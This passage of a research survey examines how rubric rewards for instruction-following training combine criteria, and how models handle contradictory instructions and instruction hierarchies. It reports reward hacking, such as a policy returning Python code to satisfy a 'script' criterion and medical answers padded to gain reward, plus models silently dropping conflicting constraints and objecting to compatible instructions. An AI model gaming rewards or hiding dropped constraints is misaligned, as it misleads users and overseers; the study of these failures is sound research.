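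MetaRubric addresses noise in the judge's verdicts. The judge gives separate scores for whether the response satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and supports it with evidence, and the method uses only the lowest score. It accepts a rewritten criterion only if the rewrite brings the judge's verdicts closer to those of a panel of reference judges. *RAR^2* (2026) addresses the noise more directly by collecting several verdicts on each criterion, estimating how reliable they are and dropping the unreliable criteria before computing the reward. It outperformed strong baselines on three benchmarks with two model sizes.

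A trivial criterion can still get more weight than an important one. If only one of the four price-rise messages avoided "sorry", the scarcity-aware reward would weight that as heavily as giving all the reasons. *CompoWorld* has no importance weights either, but a task is complete only when every criterion is met, so no criterion is optional. POW3R's human weights offer some protection, but its factors can still reverse the order of two criteria. For example, a criterion with a human weight of 2 and a factor of 1.5 gets a training weight of 3, while one with a human weight of 4 and a factor of 0.67 gets only 2.68. MetaRubric's ordering rule prevents such reversals between levels, provided the labels reflect what the user cares about.

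## Requirements that other successes cannot make up for

When the reward is a weighted sum of scores for each requirement, a response can miss the most important requirement and recover the points by meeting easier ones. Researchers call this compensation.

Suppose the company considers the three reasons (c2) essential, because customers who don't know why the price is rising may cancel. The fractional reward gives A and B the same score, 0.75, even though A leaves out a reason and B includes all three. Adding easy criteria makes the problem worse. If the rubric also has criteria for a greeting and a closing line, a short, warm message with both but no reasons scores 5/6, or 0.83, while a message like B with neither scores 3/6, or 0.50.

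A gate prevents this by multiplying the whole reward by the result on the essential criterion:

r = c2 × (c1 + c2 + c3 + c4) / 4

B keeps its 0.75, and A, C and D get 0. GRPO then gives B an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, the gate gives B credit despite its excess length. But it also penalizes A as much as D, although A is the better message.

### What each rule forbids

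Other rules limit compensation in different ways. A veto has the same formula as a gate but applies to something the response must not do. If c4 carries a veto, the reward is

r = c4 × (c1 + c2 + c3 + c4) / 4

and any message with "sorry" in it gets 0.

Conjunctive groups apply the all-or-nothing rule to parts of the rubric. The designer divides the criteria into groups, and a group earns its weight W only if the response meets every criterion in it:

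r = (W₁ × product of group 1 + W₂ × product of group 2 + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Strict priority sorts the criteria into levels and compares responses on the highest level first. Lower levels matter only when responses tie on all the levels above. Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, write this rule as

minimize V₁, then V₂, then V₃, …

where Vₖ is the total violation at level k. They use it to translate requests such as travel plans into problems for an optimization program, so their results aren't evidence about training with such a rule. For yes/no criteria, a weighted sum produces the same order if each weight exceeds the total of all the lower ones, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. With 20 criteria in strict order, the highest weight would be 524,288 times the lowest.

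The last rule sets a minimum for how well the policy meets a requirement on average. It adds the requirement to the reward with a multiplier λ, which rises while the average s is below the minimum τ:

new λ = max(0, λ − η × (s − τ))

where η is the step size.

| Rule | What it forbids | Result for the price-rise messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on c2 | Any reward without all three reasons | B 0.75; A, C and D 0 |
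| Veto on c4 | Any reward for a message with "sorry" | A and B 0.75; C and D 0.50 |
| Groups {c1, c2} and {c3, c4} | Credit for part of a group | A, B and D 0.50; C 0 |
| Strict priority, c2 first | Outweighing a missing reason with other successes | B first, A second, C and D tied |
| Minimum for c2 with a multiplier | A low average over many messages | Depends on the current λ |

The groups in the table don't protect the reasons. B earns nothing for its complete list because it is too long, and it ties with D, which fails both constraints in the first group. Success in one group can also still make up for failure in another. Some rules are milder, such as the cap in Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization, which stops general polish from earning more than a weak rubric score.

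### A gate with partial credit

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones, with weights from 1 to 3. Scores can be fractional, so the gate needs a rule for partial success. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, but it drops to 0 in any of these cases:

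- an essential criterion scores below 0.5;
- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1;
- the response gets stuck in repetition or mixes languages.

A response can therefore fall slightly short on one essential criterion but not on two.

Before applying the gate, the method stretches the scores on each criterion to widen the differences within a group of responses. If every response does well on a criterion but their scores differ, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. This can reduce a good response's reward to 0. Suppose a response scores 0.96 on two essential criteria, and the group's scores on each range from 0.96 to 1. Both of its scores become 0.5, which counts as partial success, so the gate sets its reward to 0.

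Yu and colleagues compared their method with training that checks only the final answer. On three training sets, their method raised the average score over 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The untrained model scored 73.5. The gains are consistent but small, and the researchers used the same 15 benchmarks to pick the best checkpoint for both methods. The comparison also changes the criteria, how they are checked and the gate together, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

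### A veto on newly found loopholes

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, provide a direct test of a veto. Their method adds prohibitions to the rubric during training:

1. It takes the highest-scoring response to a prompt and compares it with an anchor, a good response that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance.
2. A judge decides whether the policy's response meets a criterion only by exploiting a loophole.
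3. If so, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Any later response that violates the prohibition gets a reward of 0.
4. If not, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two responses into an ordinary criterion.

In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the policy returned Python code. The rubric required only "a script", so the code passed. The judge added a criterion requiring a broadcast script rather than a program.

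The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with different parts of the method. The second to fourth rows below leave out step 4:

| Training | InFoBench | FollowBench, pass rate | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 81.2 | 62.8 | 2.0 |
| Prohibitions as ordinary criteria | 80.8 | 63.4 | 3.4 |
| Prohibitions as vetoes | 82.9 | 64.4 | 5.3 |
| Vetoes, but no anchor for comparison | 77.4 | 59.3 | 4.4 |
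| Full method | 83.9 | 68.5 | 10.7 |

Changing the prohibitions from ordinary criteria to vetoes improved all three scores, though only by one or two points on the two instruction-following benchmarks. Without the anchor, the same veto did worse on both benchmarks than the fixed rubric because the judge's decisions were less reliable. Human reviewers agreed with 67.1% of them, compared with 99.1% when the judge could see an anchor. Li and colleagues point out that a veto amplifies the effect of a badly specified constraint.

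### A minimum enforced by a multiplier

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HIPO*, set a minimum for compliance with the system prompt. The policy should satisfy the user as well as it can while its average compliance stays at or above 0.7. A judge scores each response twice from 0 to 1, once for compliance and once for how well it serves the user. HIPO normalizes the two scores separately within the response group and adds them:

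A = A(user) + λ × A(system)

The price-rise messages show how λ works. Suppose c2 is the requirement with a minimum, and the score to maximize is the share of the other three constraints that a message meets. A meets all three, so it gets +1.73 on that score and the rest get −0.58. On c2, B gets +1.73 and the rest get −0.58. When λ is 0, training favours only A. When λ reaches 1, A and B tie at +1.15, and above 1, B leads. With a minimum of 0.7 and a step size of 0.1, λ would rise from 0 to above 1 in 23 steps if the share of messages giving all the reasons stayed at a quarter. Once that share exceeds the minimum, λ falls again.

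The researchers trained on 1,800 pairs of system prompts and user requests. In half of them, the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. These are the scores on the conflicting test pairs, with compliance first and service to the user second:

| Model | Untrained | Compliance only | User only | HIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
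| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.70 / 0.56 |

HIPO brought compliance to about 0.7 and kept much of the benefit to the user. However, Chen and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed-weight sum, so the results don't show that a changing multiplier is better than a well-chosen constant.

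A minimum average also permits failures in individual responses. A model that follows 70% of system prompts perfectly and ignores the rest would satisfy it. Phi-3's compliance was only 0.68 on conflicting pairs but 0.74 on compatible ones, for an average of 0.71. Easy prompts made up for difficult ones, so compensation now occurred across responses in the dataset rather than across criteria within a response.

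The multiplier also can't help when every response in a group complies equally badly, because the normalized compliance scores are then all 0 and stay 0 when multiplied by a larger λ.

### ProRubric: a controlled test

*HIPO* and *Robust Rubric Rewards* both change several parts of training together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) isolates the way a reward combines its criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to answer medical questions, using rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria. They then measured two things with criteria from HealthBench:

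- **Coverage** is the score on criteria written for each question, similar to the criteria used in training.
- **Appropriateness** is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training didn't use. They include whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

With a weighted sum as the reward, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became about four times as long. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria. One criterion was that a long text must not bury the referral.

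#### What the reward encourages

If the reward sums the scores for each requirement, a reminder to drink water can add as much reward as the correct decision about whether the patient needs urgent care, and the policy can produce the reminder far more reliably.

The researchers checked this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded the average change in reward, in points out of 100:

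| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When scores are summed, a response gains more by naming one more item than it loses by dropping its main advice. Grouping removes the reward for naming an item but doesn't increase the penalty for dropping the main advice. Even ProRubric subtracts only 2.2 points for dropping it, about twice as much as a paraphrase changes the score.

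#### How ProRubric groups the criteria

ProRubric, the paper's own method, works in four steps:

1. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, investigating the cause and deciding where the patient should go.
2. It rewrites each group as a single description. The description ends with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids the group regardless of what else the response contains.
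3. Each group gets the combined weight of its criteria.
4. During training, the judge gives one yes/no verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted share of groups that pass.

The value of meeting a criterion now depends on the rest of its group. Suppose the policy meets each of a group's five equally weighted criteria 60% of the time, independently. For any one criterion, the other four all hold in 0.6⁴, or 13%, of responses, so improving on it is worth 5 × 0.13 = 0.65 times as much as under a sum. At 90%, it is worth 3.3 times as much. The reward therefore favours finishing a nearly complete group over meeting single criteria from several groups.

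#### Results

The researchers trained each version three times:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
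| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with four grades per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the same criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost by summing their scores, or about a third. Shortening responses by 42% recovered only 1.1 points. Tripling the weights of critical criteria and penalizing unnecessary tests didn't help. This is strong evidence that scoring criteria separately and adding up the credit caused part of the loss.

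An overall rating did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version with partial credit for each group, so this result isn't evidence that a strict rule works best. None of the three rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

Changing the combination rule solves only part of the problem. ProRubric's appropriateness is still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. The reward adds up the groups, so adding material can still raise it, and responses average 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Part of the remaining loss comes from an incomplete rubric. Adding a single heavily weighted criterion for answering the question directly and staying within its scope raised appropriateness to 43.1 under ProRubric and to 34.2 under the sum, where it helped almost as much as grouping did.

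The methods' ranking also depends somewhat on the judge. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also put the untrained model first and the weighted sum last, but it scored grouping with unchanged criteria at 22.4 and ProRubric at 20.3. The advantage of grouping is therefore better supported than the advantage of rewriting the groups.

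#### Does this apply to constraint following?

The loss is probably not the same size outside clinical advice. In a separate test with four general criteria for appropriateness, training on a weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric scored higher than the weighted sum in all four areas, by 6.8 to 13.3 points.

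The medical rubrics rewarded added material and rarely penalized it. An instruction like the price-rise request has a word limit, so a message padded past that limit fails one of its four constraints. A user's own constraints also describe what the user wants more directly than a generated list of medical topics does.

Compensation works the same way in both settings. But the all-or-nothing reward, which treats the whole rubric as one conjunctive group, had no consistent advantage in the earlier comparisons on program-checked constraints. Of the studies in this section, *CARE* is the closest to constraint following, and its veto brought modest gains.

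### The cost of a gate

Gates bring back the sparse rewards that partial credit was meant to avoid. If the policy meets an essential criterion 25% of the time, all eight responses in a group fail it in 10% of groups. If it meets the criterion only 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups. Groups where every response fails provide no training signal. ProRubric with a single group had this problem, with identical rewards within about two thirds of its response groups, which may be why its coverage was lower.

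Strict priority still provides a training signal in such groups, because the responses differ on the lower-priority constraints. But if every message lacks a reason, training reinforces the short, warm ones, and the policy gets better at the easy constraints without learning the essential one.

A gate also makes a wrong verdict more harmful. Under the fractional reward, a mistaken "no" on one of four criteria lowers the reward by 0.25. On an essential criterion with a gate, it reduces the whole reward to 0. If a rubric has five essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each of them 5% of the time, a perfect response gets 0 in 23% of cases. A mistaken "yes" can do as much harm. When all eight responses in a group fail the essential criterion and the judge passes one by mistake, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 if it earns any reward, and the others get −0.38. The judge that Yu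 and colleagues trained for their gate was right on 95.0% of individual criteria but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of responses, which had about three criteria each.

#### Softer gates

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, reduce this cost by letting some credit through a failed gate. Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to mark which criteria depend on others. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on the facts being right. If criterion i depends on criterion j, its adjusted score is

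qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ) × ρ)

where pᵢ is the judge's score for i, qⱼ is the adjusted score for j, and ρ is the share of credit that survives if j fails. The researchers set ρ to 0.6 for weak dependencies and 0.2 for strong ones. For criteria that apply only under a condition, ρ is 0. With several prerequisites, the method multiplies the factors in brackets. If ρ is 1 throughout, the result is the ordinary sum, and if it is 0 and the verdicts are yes or no, the result is a hard gate.

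If the other three constraints on the price-rise message depend strongly on the reasons, A gets 0.15, B gets 0.75, and C and D each get 0.10. B is still far ahead, but A now ranks above C and D. The rule also accounts for a judge's uncertainty. If the judge scores the reasons at 0.5, the other criteria keep 60% of their credit.

The average scores on three benchmarks, covering medicine, writing and law, were:

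| Model | Weighted sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than the plain sum on every benchmark for both models, and soft gates did better. Lv and colleagues attribute the hard gates' weakness to noisy verdicts, which fits the arithmetic above. The scores are averages of three runs, and the 6- to 7-point gains are among the largest in this section.

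#### Choosing what is essential

Someone must also decide which criteria are essential, and the choice can reverse the result. If the company sends its announcement as a text message, the word limit may matter more than the reasons. A gate on c1 would give A 0.75, C 0.50, and B and D nothing, whereas under the gate on c2 only B received any reward.

Users rarely say which constraints are essential. In *Robust Rubric Rewards*, several language models propose essential and additional criteria, and a further step keeps those that most of the models agree on. This agreement doesn't show that the user has the same priorities, and in *Rubrics as Rewards*, importance labels assigned by a model brought no improvement. Marking every constraint as essential avoids the choice but turns the gate into the all-or-nothing reward.

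## Instructions whose constraints contradict each other

Suppose the company adds a fifth constraint to its request for a price-rise message:

- c5: use at least 120 words.

No message can have at most 80 words and at least 120, so c1 and c5 contradict each other. The all-or-nothing reward is now 0 for every possible response, and the policy learns nothing from the request. The fractional reward still ranks the responses, and its maximum is four fifths. The table shows a group of four:

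| Response | Constraints met | Fractional reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, warm message with all three reasons | c1, c2, c3, c4 | 0.8 | +0.90 |
| Long, warm message with all three reasons | c2, c3, c4, c5 | 0.8 | +0.90 |
| Short message plus a note about the conflict, 85 words in total | c2, c3, c4 | 0.6 | −0.30 |
| Only a question: "Should I keep to 80 words or write at least 120?" | c1, c4 | 0.4 | −1.51 |

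The two messages at the top each drop a constraint without telling the user, and training makes both more likely. The question discloses the problem most clearly and gets the lowest reward. The note lowers the reward only because it pushes the total past 80 words. A shorter note would not change the reward.

The all-or-nothing reward encourages the same habit indirectly. On compatible instructions, a complete message earns 1 and a question earns 0, so the policy learns to answer every time. Contradictory instructions produce no update that could correct this. Both rewards therefore favour silent selection, in which the model follows one of the contradictory constraints and drops the other without saying so.

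A graded reward also determines which constraint the policy learns to drop. Under ScopeIF's formula, with each limit as its own scale, an otherwise perfect message gets 0.87 at 80 words and 0.84 at 120 words. The policy would learn to prefer the shorter message because of how the formula measures distance, whether or not the company prefers it.

### Contradictory or merely difficult

A constraint that the policy never meets may be impossible or just difficult, like the original combination of 80 words and three reasons. In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) needed a rule for telling the two apart because they reward one model, the Instructor, for writing instructions that another model, the Follower, can't follow. The Instructor adds constraints to simple requests, and its reward is 1 minus the share of constraints that the Follower meets.

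The Instructor could easily earn this reward by writing contradictory constraints. If two of five constraints exclude each other, the Follower meets at most four, so the Instructor gets at least 0.2 however good the Follower becomes. The constraint types the Instructor can choose from even include "contradictory constraints", such as a five-character quotation of 1,000 words. A third model, the Filter, therefore checks every instruction. If an instruction is contradictory, the Instructor gets no reward and the Follower doesn't train on it.

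The Filter's prompt describes five kinds of conflict. Applied to the price-rise message, they look like this:

| Kind of conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| Incompatible values for one attribute | At most 80 words and at least 120 |
| Incompatible structures | A single sentence in three paragraphs |
| Incompatible languages | Entirely in French, with an English greeting |
| A fixed phrase that another rule would change | Open with "Dear Customers" and use only lowercase letters |
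| An impossible quantity or source | Give five reasons from notes that contain three, and add none |

An instruction is contradictory only if no response could satisfy every constraint. A tight word limit with a lot of required content doesn't count as a conflict. One of the prompt's examples of a compatible instruction asks for a book review of at most 100 words that covers three plot points and two characters and has a fixed opening and ending. To reject an instruction, the Filter must name the constraints that exclude each other and explain why. If its analysis shows only that the task is difficult, it must accept the instruction, which keeps difficult instructions in the training set.

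The prompt asks for a pair of mutually exclusive constraints, but some contradictions involve three. Suppose the message must give all three reasons, put each reason in its own sentence, and have at most two sentences. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three. A filter that checks only for exclusive pairs would accept this instruction.

### How often models report a contradiction

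He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *ConInstruct*, a benchmark that tests how models handle contradictory instructions. They wrote 100 simple requests for tasks such as emails, plans and reviews, and GPT-4o added constraints on content, keywords, phrases, length, format and style. It then added more constraints, each contradicting one already in the instruction. For example, one email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

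Two annotators corrected the results and a third reviewed them. They revised any conflict that depended on interpretation, such as a limit of 150 to 200 words in an email that must also be "brief". The researchers then added one contradictory constraint at a time to the end of an instruction, producing 864 instructions with one conflict each.

When asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, the best models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 87.3%. A model that always answered yes would score about 67% on an even mix of contradictory and compatible instructions.

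Models did much worse when they were given the instructions without being asked about conflicts. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o wrote a response without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, either by asking for clarification (36%) or by resolving the conflict itself and telling the user (9%). Models alerted the user more often when there were more conflicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's alert rate rose from 32% with one or two conflicts to 64% with five or six.

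The gap between detecting and reporting fits the incentive in the first table, although ConInstruct can't show that reward design caused it.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *VCIFBench*, ran a similar test with instructions about videos. Their Conflict-100 set has 70 contradictions between two constraints and 30 that arise only when three are combined. In one case, a description of a cooking video had to mention the visible ingredients, but its nouns could refer only to people or utensils. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, each answered all 100 instructions. They detected the conflict in only 60 of the 1,000 responses and identified every constraint involved in 54 of those. For 65 of the 100 instructions, no model detected the conflict.

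Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the videos, so Xu and colleagues looked separately at 152 well-formed responses that described the video accurately. Of these, 94.1% attempted the task without recognizing the conflict. When a requirement to include something contradicted a prohibition, 23 of 25 responses followed the requirement.

More recent results on open models are similar. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 models with up to 122 billion parameters on instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two naming styles for the same data fields. Among replies that followed one of the two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% mentioned the conflict or hedged. They counted these replies with keyword patterns, which can miss unusual wording. The figure also excludes replies that followed neither instruction, such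 as those that only asked a question, so it may understate how often models mention the conflict.

The newest proprietary models in these tests are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Later models may report conflicts more often.

Users also can't easily predict which constraint a model will drop. In ConInstruct, models were more likely to follow a constraint that appeared later in the instruction. Laddha and colleagues found the opposite within a single message, where models followed the first of two conflicting lines 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. When the lines came in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time.

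### Four answers and their rewards

A designer who wants something better than silent selection has to decide what the right response to a contradiction is. There are four main answers:

| Answer | Reward | Best response to the price-rise request |
|---|---|---|
| Remove contradictory prompts from training | None, because the policy never sees the prompt | Undefined |
| Follow the source with more authority | Credit for the higher-ranking constraint only | At most 80 words, if that is company policy and an employee asked for 120 |
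| Let a later instruction replace an earlier one | Credit for constraints in force, and a penalty for obeying replaced ones | At least 120 words, if the user asked for this later |
| Name the conflict or ask | Credit for identifying a real conflict, and a penalty for inventing one | A message with a note, or a question |

#### Removing contradictory prompts

The simplest answer is to remove contradictory prompts, as *SEIF* and several benchmarks do. This prevents the fractional reward from training the policy to choose which constraints to follow without telling the user, but it doesn't teach the policy what to do when a user contradicts themselves.

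The result also depends on the filter, which in *SEIF* is a frozen copy of the latest Follower and can be a small model. On ConInstruct's detection test, two of the models that Ren and colleagues trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 32.8% and 57.9%, compared with 49.4% for random guessing. *SEIF*'s prompt is more detailed and includes worked examples, so the Filter may do better than these scores suggest. The full method raised the 7B model's IFEval score from 73.9% to 78.6%, but this doesn't show how many contradictions the Filter caught.

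A missed contradiction only wastes samples under the all-or-nothing reward, but under the fractional reward it trains silent selection.

#### Following the source with more authority

Many contradictions arise between instructions from different sources. Suppose a company's system prompt limits every customer message to 80 words, and an employee asks for at least 120. An instruction hierarchy resolves the conflict by ranking the sources, usually with the system prompt first, then the developer, the user and tool outputs.

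Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, define the rule with sets. B is the set of responses that are still acceptable, and it starts out containing every possible response. Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy source i. Starting with the highest-ranking source, the rule updates B as follows:

new B = B ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise B stays the same

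The system prompt limits B to messages of at most 80 words. None of them has 120 words, so the employee's length limit has no effect. But if C covers everything the employee asked for, including the three reasons, the rule also discards the reasons. To keep them, the rule has to process the employee's constraints one at a time.

Each task in the dataset pairs a higher-ranking instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON", with a conflicting message from a lower-ranking source. A program checks only whether the response follows the higher-ranking instruction. The instructions are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means that the model followed the lower-ranking source. Some tasks combine two to six constraints.

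After training on this data, GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Many of the benchmarks involve deliberate attempts to override instructions, so the average is less informative about ordinary mistakes. General quality fell slightly. The model's win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 model dropped from 71% to 66%, and a user preference score dropped from 0.46 to 0.40.

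Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, built VerIH, a dataset with conflicts closer to everyday ones. Each of its 7,192 examples pairs a program-checkable constraint in the system prompt with a task from the user. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user requests to contradict the system prompt. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, while the rewritten user request is for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal without special formatting. The original program still computes the reward by checking for the highlighted sections.

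The table shows scores on IHEval, a benchmark with separate tests for conflicting and compatible instructions. Both the untrained and the trained models received a hint to follow the system prompt in a conflict:

| Model | Conflicting: before / after | Compatible: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3% / 57.2% | 83.6% / 87.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% / 63.5% | 89.0% / 89.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8% / 66.0% | 90.1% / 91.3% |
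| Qwen3.6-35B | 91.0% / 92.5% | 94.3% / 94.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0% / 38.3% | 47.2% / 69.8% |

Training helped four of the models a lot, and none of them got worse at following compatible instructions. The newest model, Qwen3.6-35B, gained little because the hint alone had already raised its score on conflicts from 71.1% to 91.0%, so a strong model may need only a clear statement of the priorities. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with random rewards instead, its IHEval score didn't improve, which suggests that the checks themselves mattered.

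Neither dataset's conflict reward covers the rest of the user's request. In the meal example, any text with eight highlighted sections passes, even if it contains no meal plan. HIPO, from the previous section, avoids this by separately scoring how well the response serves the user.

Two to four ranks may also be too few for AI agents, which can receive instructions from project files, other agents and several people at once. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling each instruction with its own priority number. Its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels. In a typical coding task, 12 style rules conflict in various ways, and the model must follow the six that take priority. The model passes a task only if its response meets every constraint that takes priority and any code works.

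The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%. An older model, GPT-5, had scored above 99% on tests with two levels. Across three versions of the coding tasks, accuracy was 7 to 24 points lower with 12 levels than with six levels and no conflicts, although the number of winning rules was the same. The decline therefore comes from having to work out which rules take priority, rather than from having more rules to follow.

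GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks without reasoning and 60.9% with high reasoning effort. If the code always worked and failures were independent, a 60.9% pass rate would mean about 92% accuracy on each of the six winning rules.

The exact priority numbers also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues changed each number by up to three without changing the order, 4% to 17% of results, depending on the model, switched between pass and fail. Some of these switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

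Some models still handle even two ranks poorly. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) report scores from 32.9% to 97.8% across 32 model configurations. Ranking sources also doesn't resolve the original price-rise request, because both length limits come from the same person.

#### Letting a later instruction replace an earlier one

Users often change their minds during a conversation. If someone asks for at most 80 words and two turns later writes "Actually, make it at least 120", the second limit replaces the first, and the model doesn't need to ask which one applies. The reward must then stop giving credit for the old limit.

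*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) introduces StateIF, a training method that tracks the status of every instruction. An instruction stays active until the user replaces or revokes it, or it expires. Exceptions are temporary, so if the user says "skip the table just this once", the request for a table becomes active again in the next turn.

The main part of the reward has two terms:

R = (weighted share of active constraints met) − λ × (weighted share of lapsed constraints still obeyed)

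The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the company asked for a table of old and new prices and later withdrew the request. A message that meets all four original constraints but still includes the table would get 1 without the penalty and 0.8 with λ = 0.2. Recently changed instructions have larger weights.

The penalty applies only if the response shows that the model is still obeying the old instruction. If the company lifts its ban on "sorry", a message without the word isn't evidence of this, because the model may have had no reason to apologize. StateIF therefore ignores lapsed constraints that only forbid something, which make up 37.8% of all lapsed constraints in its data. It also doesn't penalize a response that satisfies both the old constraint and its replacement, such as a 70-word message after the limit rises from 80 words to 120.

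The training data come from simulated 30-turn conversations in which one model plays the user, another answers, and a third records which instructions are active. The policy also learns to list each instruction's current status before it answers, and gets extra reward if its list matches the third model's record.

StateIF improved the 4B, 8B and 32B Qwen3 models by an average of 6.4, 10.3 and 12.7 points, respectively, across nine scores on five benchmarks. The effect was clearest on SEQUOR, where users add and replace constraints over long conversations. During the first 30 turns, the share of responses that met every constraint fell by 32.5 points for the untrained 32B model and 3.0 points for the trained one. These comparisons test the whole method, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

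StateIF had no such advantage on MultiChallenge, where users don't withdraw constraints. It scored 50.9% there, while ImpRIF, a method for complex single instructions, scored 57.8% with the same base model.

Replacement is harder to justify when both constraints appear in the same message. Nothing in the price-rise request suggests that "at least 120 words" corrects "at most 80 words". The company may have combined two templates by mistake. Benchmarks differ on how to handle such cases. Under ManyIH-Bench's rules, the later of two instructions with equal priority wins, and an evaluation prompt in IH-Challenge gives the same rule. ConInstruct also puts the contradictory constraint last, but treats asking the user as the best response. A model trained to follow the later instruction would therefore do badly on ConInstruct's measure.

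#### Naming the conflict or asking

Rewarding a response for telling the user about the conflict requires a different rubric. For the price-rise request, a designer could replace c1 and c5 with one criterion for meeting either length limit and another for disclosing the conflict. The program should count only the words of the message itself, so that a note about the conflict doesn't break the limit. A message with all three reasons then scores 0.8 without the note and 1 with it.

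A response that only asks a question still scores just 0.6, for being short, avoiding "sorry" and naming the conflict. If asking is the right response, the reward has to treat it as a separate kind of success instead of grading it as a failed message.

### When asking is worse than choosing

He and colleagues consider a request for clarification the most desirable response because it leaves the decision to the user. However, it also delays the work. Suppose the version that the user wants is worth 1, the other version is worth w, and the model guesses correctly with probability p. Choosing is then worth p + (1 − p) × w on average. If waiting for an answer costs k, asking is worth 1 − k, so asking is better only when

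k < (1 − p) × (1 − w)

For a draft, w is high because the user can request the other version. With w = 0.8 and an even chance of guessing right, asking is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the reward by less than 0.1. If one limit is almost certainly a typo, with p = 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.01. But if an agent is about to send the message to every customer, the wrong version may be worth nothing, and with an even chance of guessing right, the threshold rises to 0.5.

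Asking also makes little sense when nobody can answer, for example when a program sends the request overnight. For most drafts, the best response is probably to choose one version and add a note, because the user gets a usable message and can see what to correct. A reward that always prefers questions would discourage this response.

### Invented conflicts

Rewarding objections creates another risk, which is that the model starts to object to compatible instructions. He and colleagues saw this when they used a prompt, without any training, to make models check for conflicts and ask about them:

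| Model | Asked about a real conflict: without / with the prompt | Asked about a conflict-free instruction, with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
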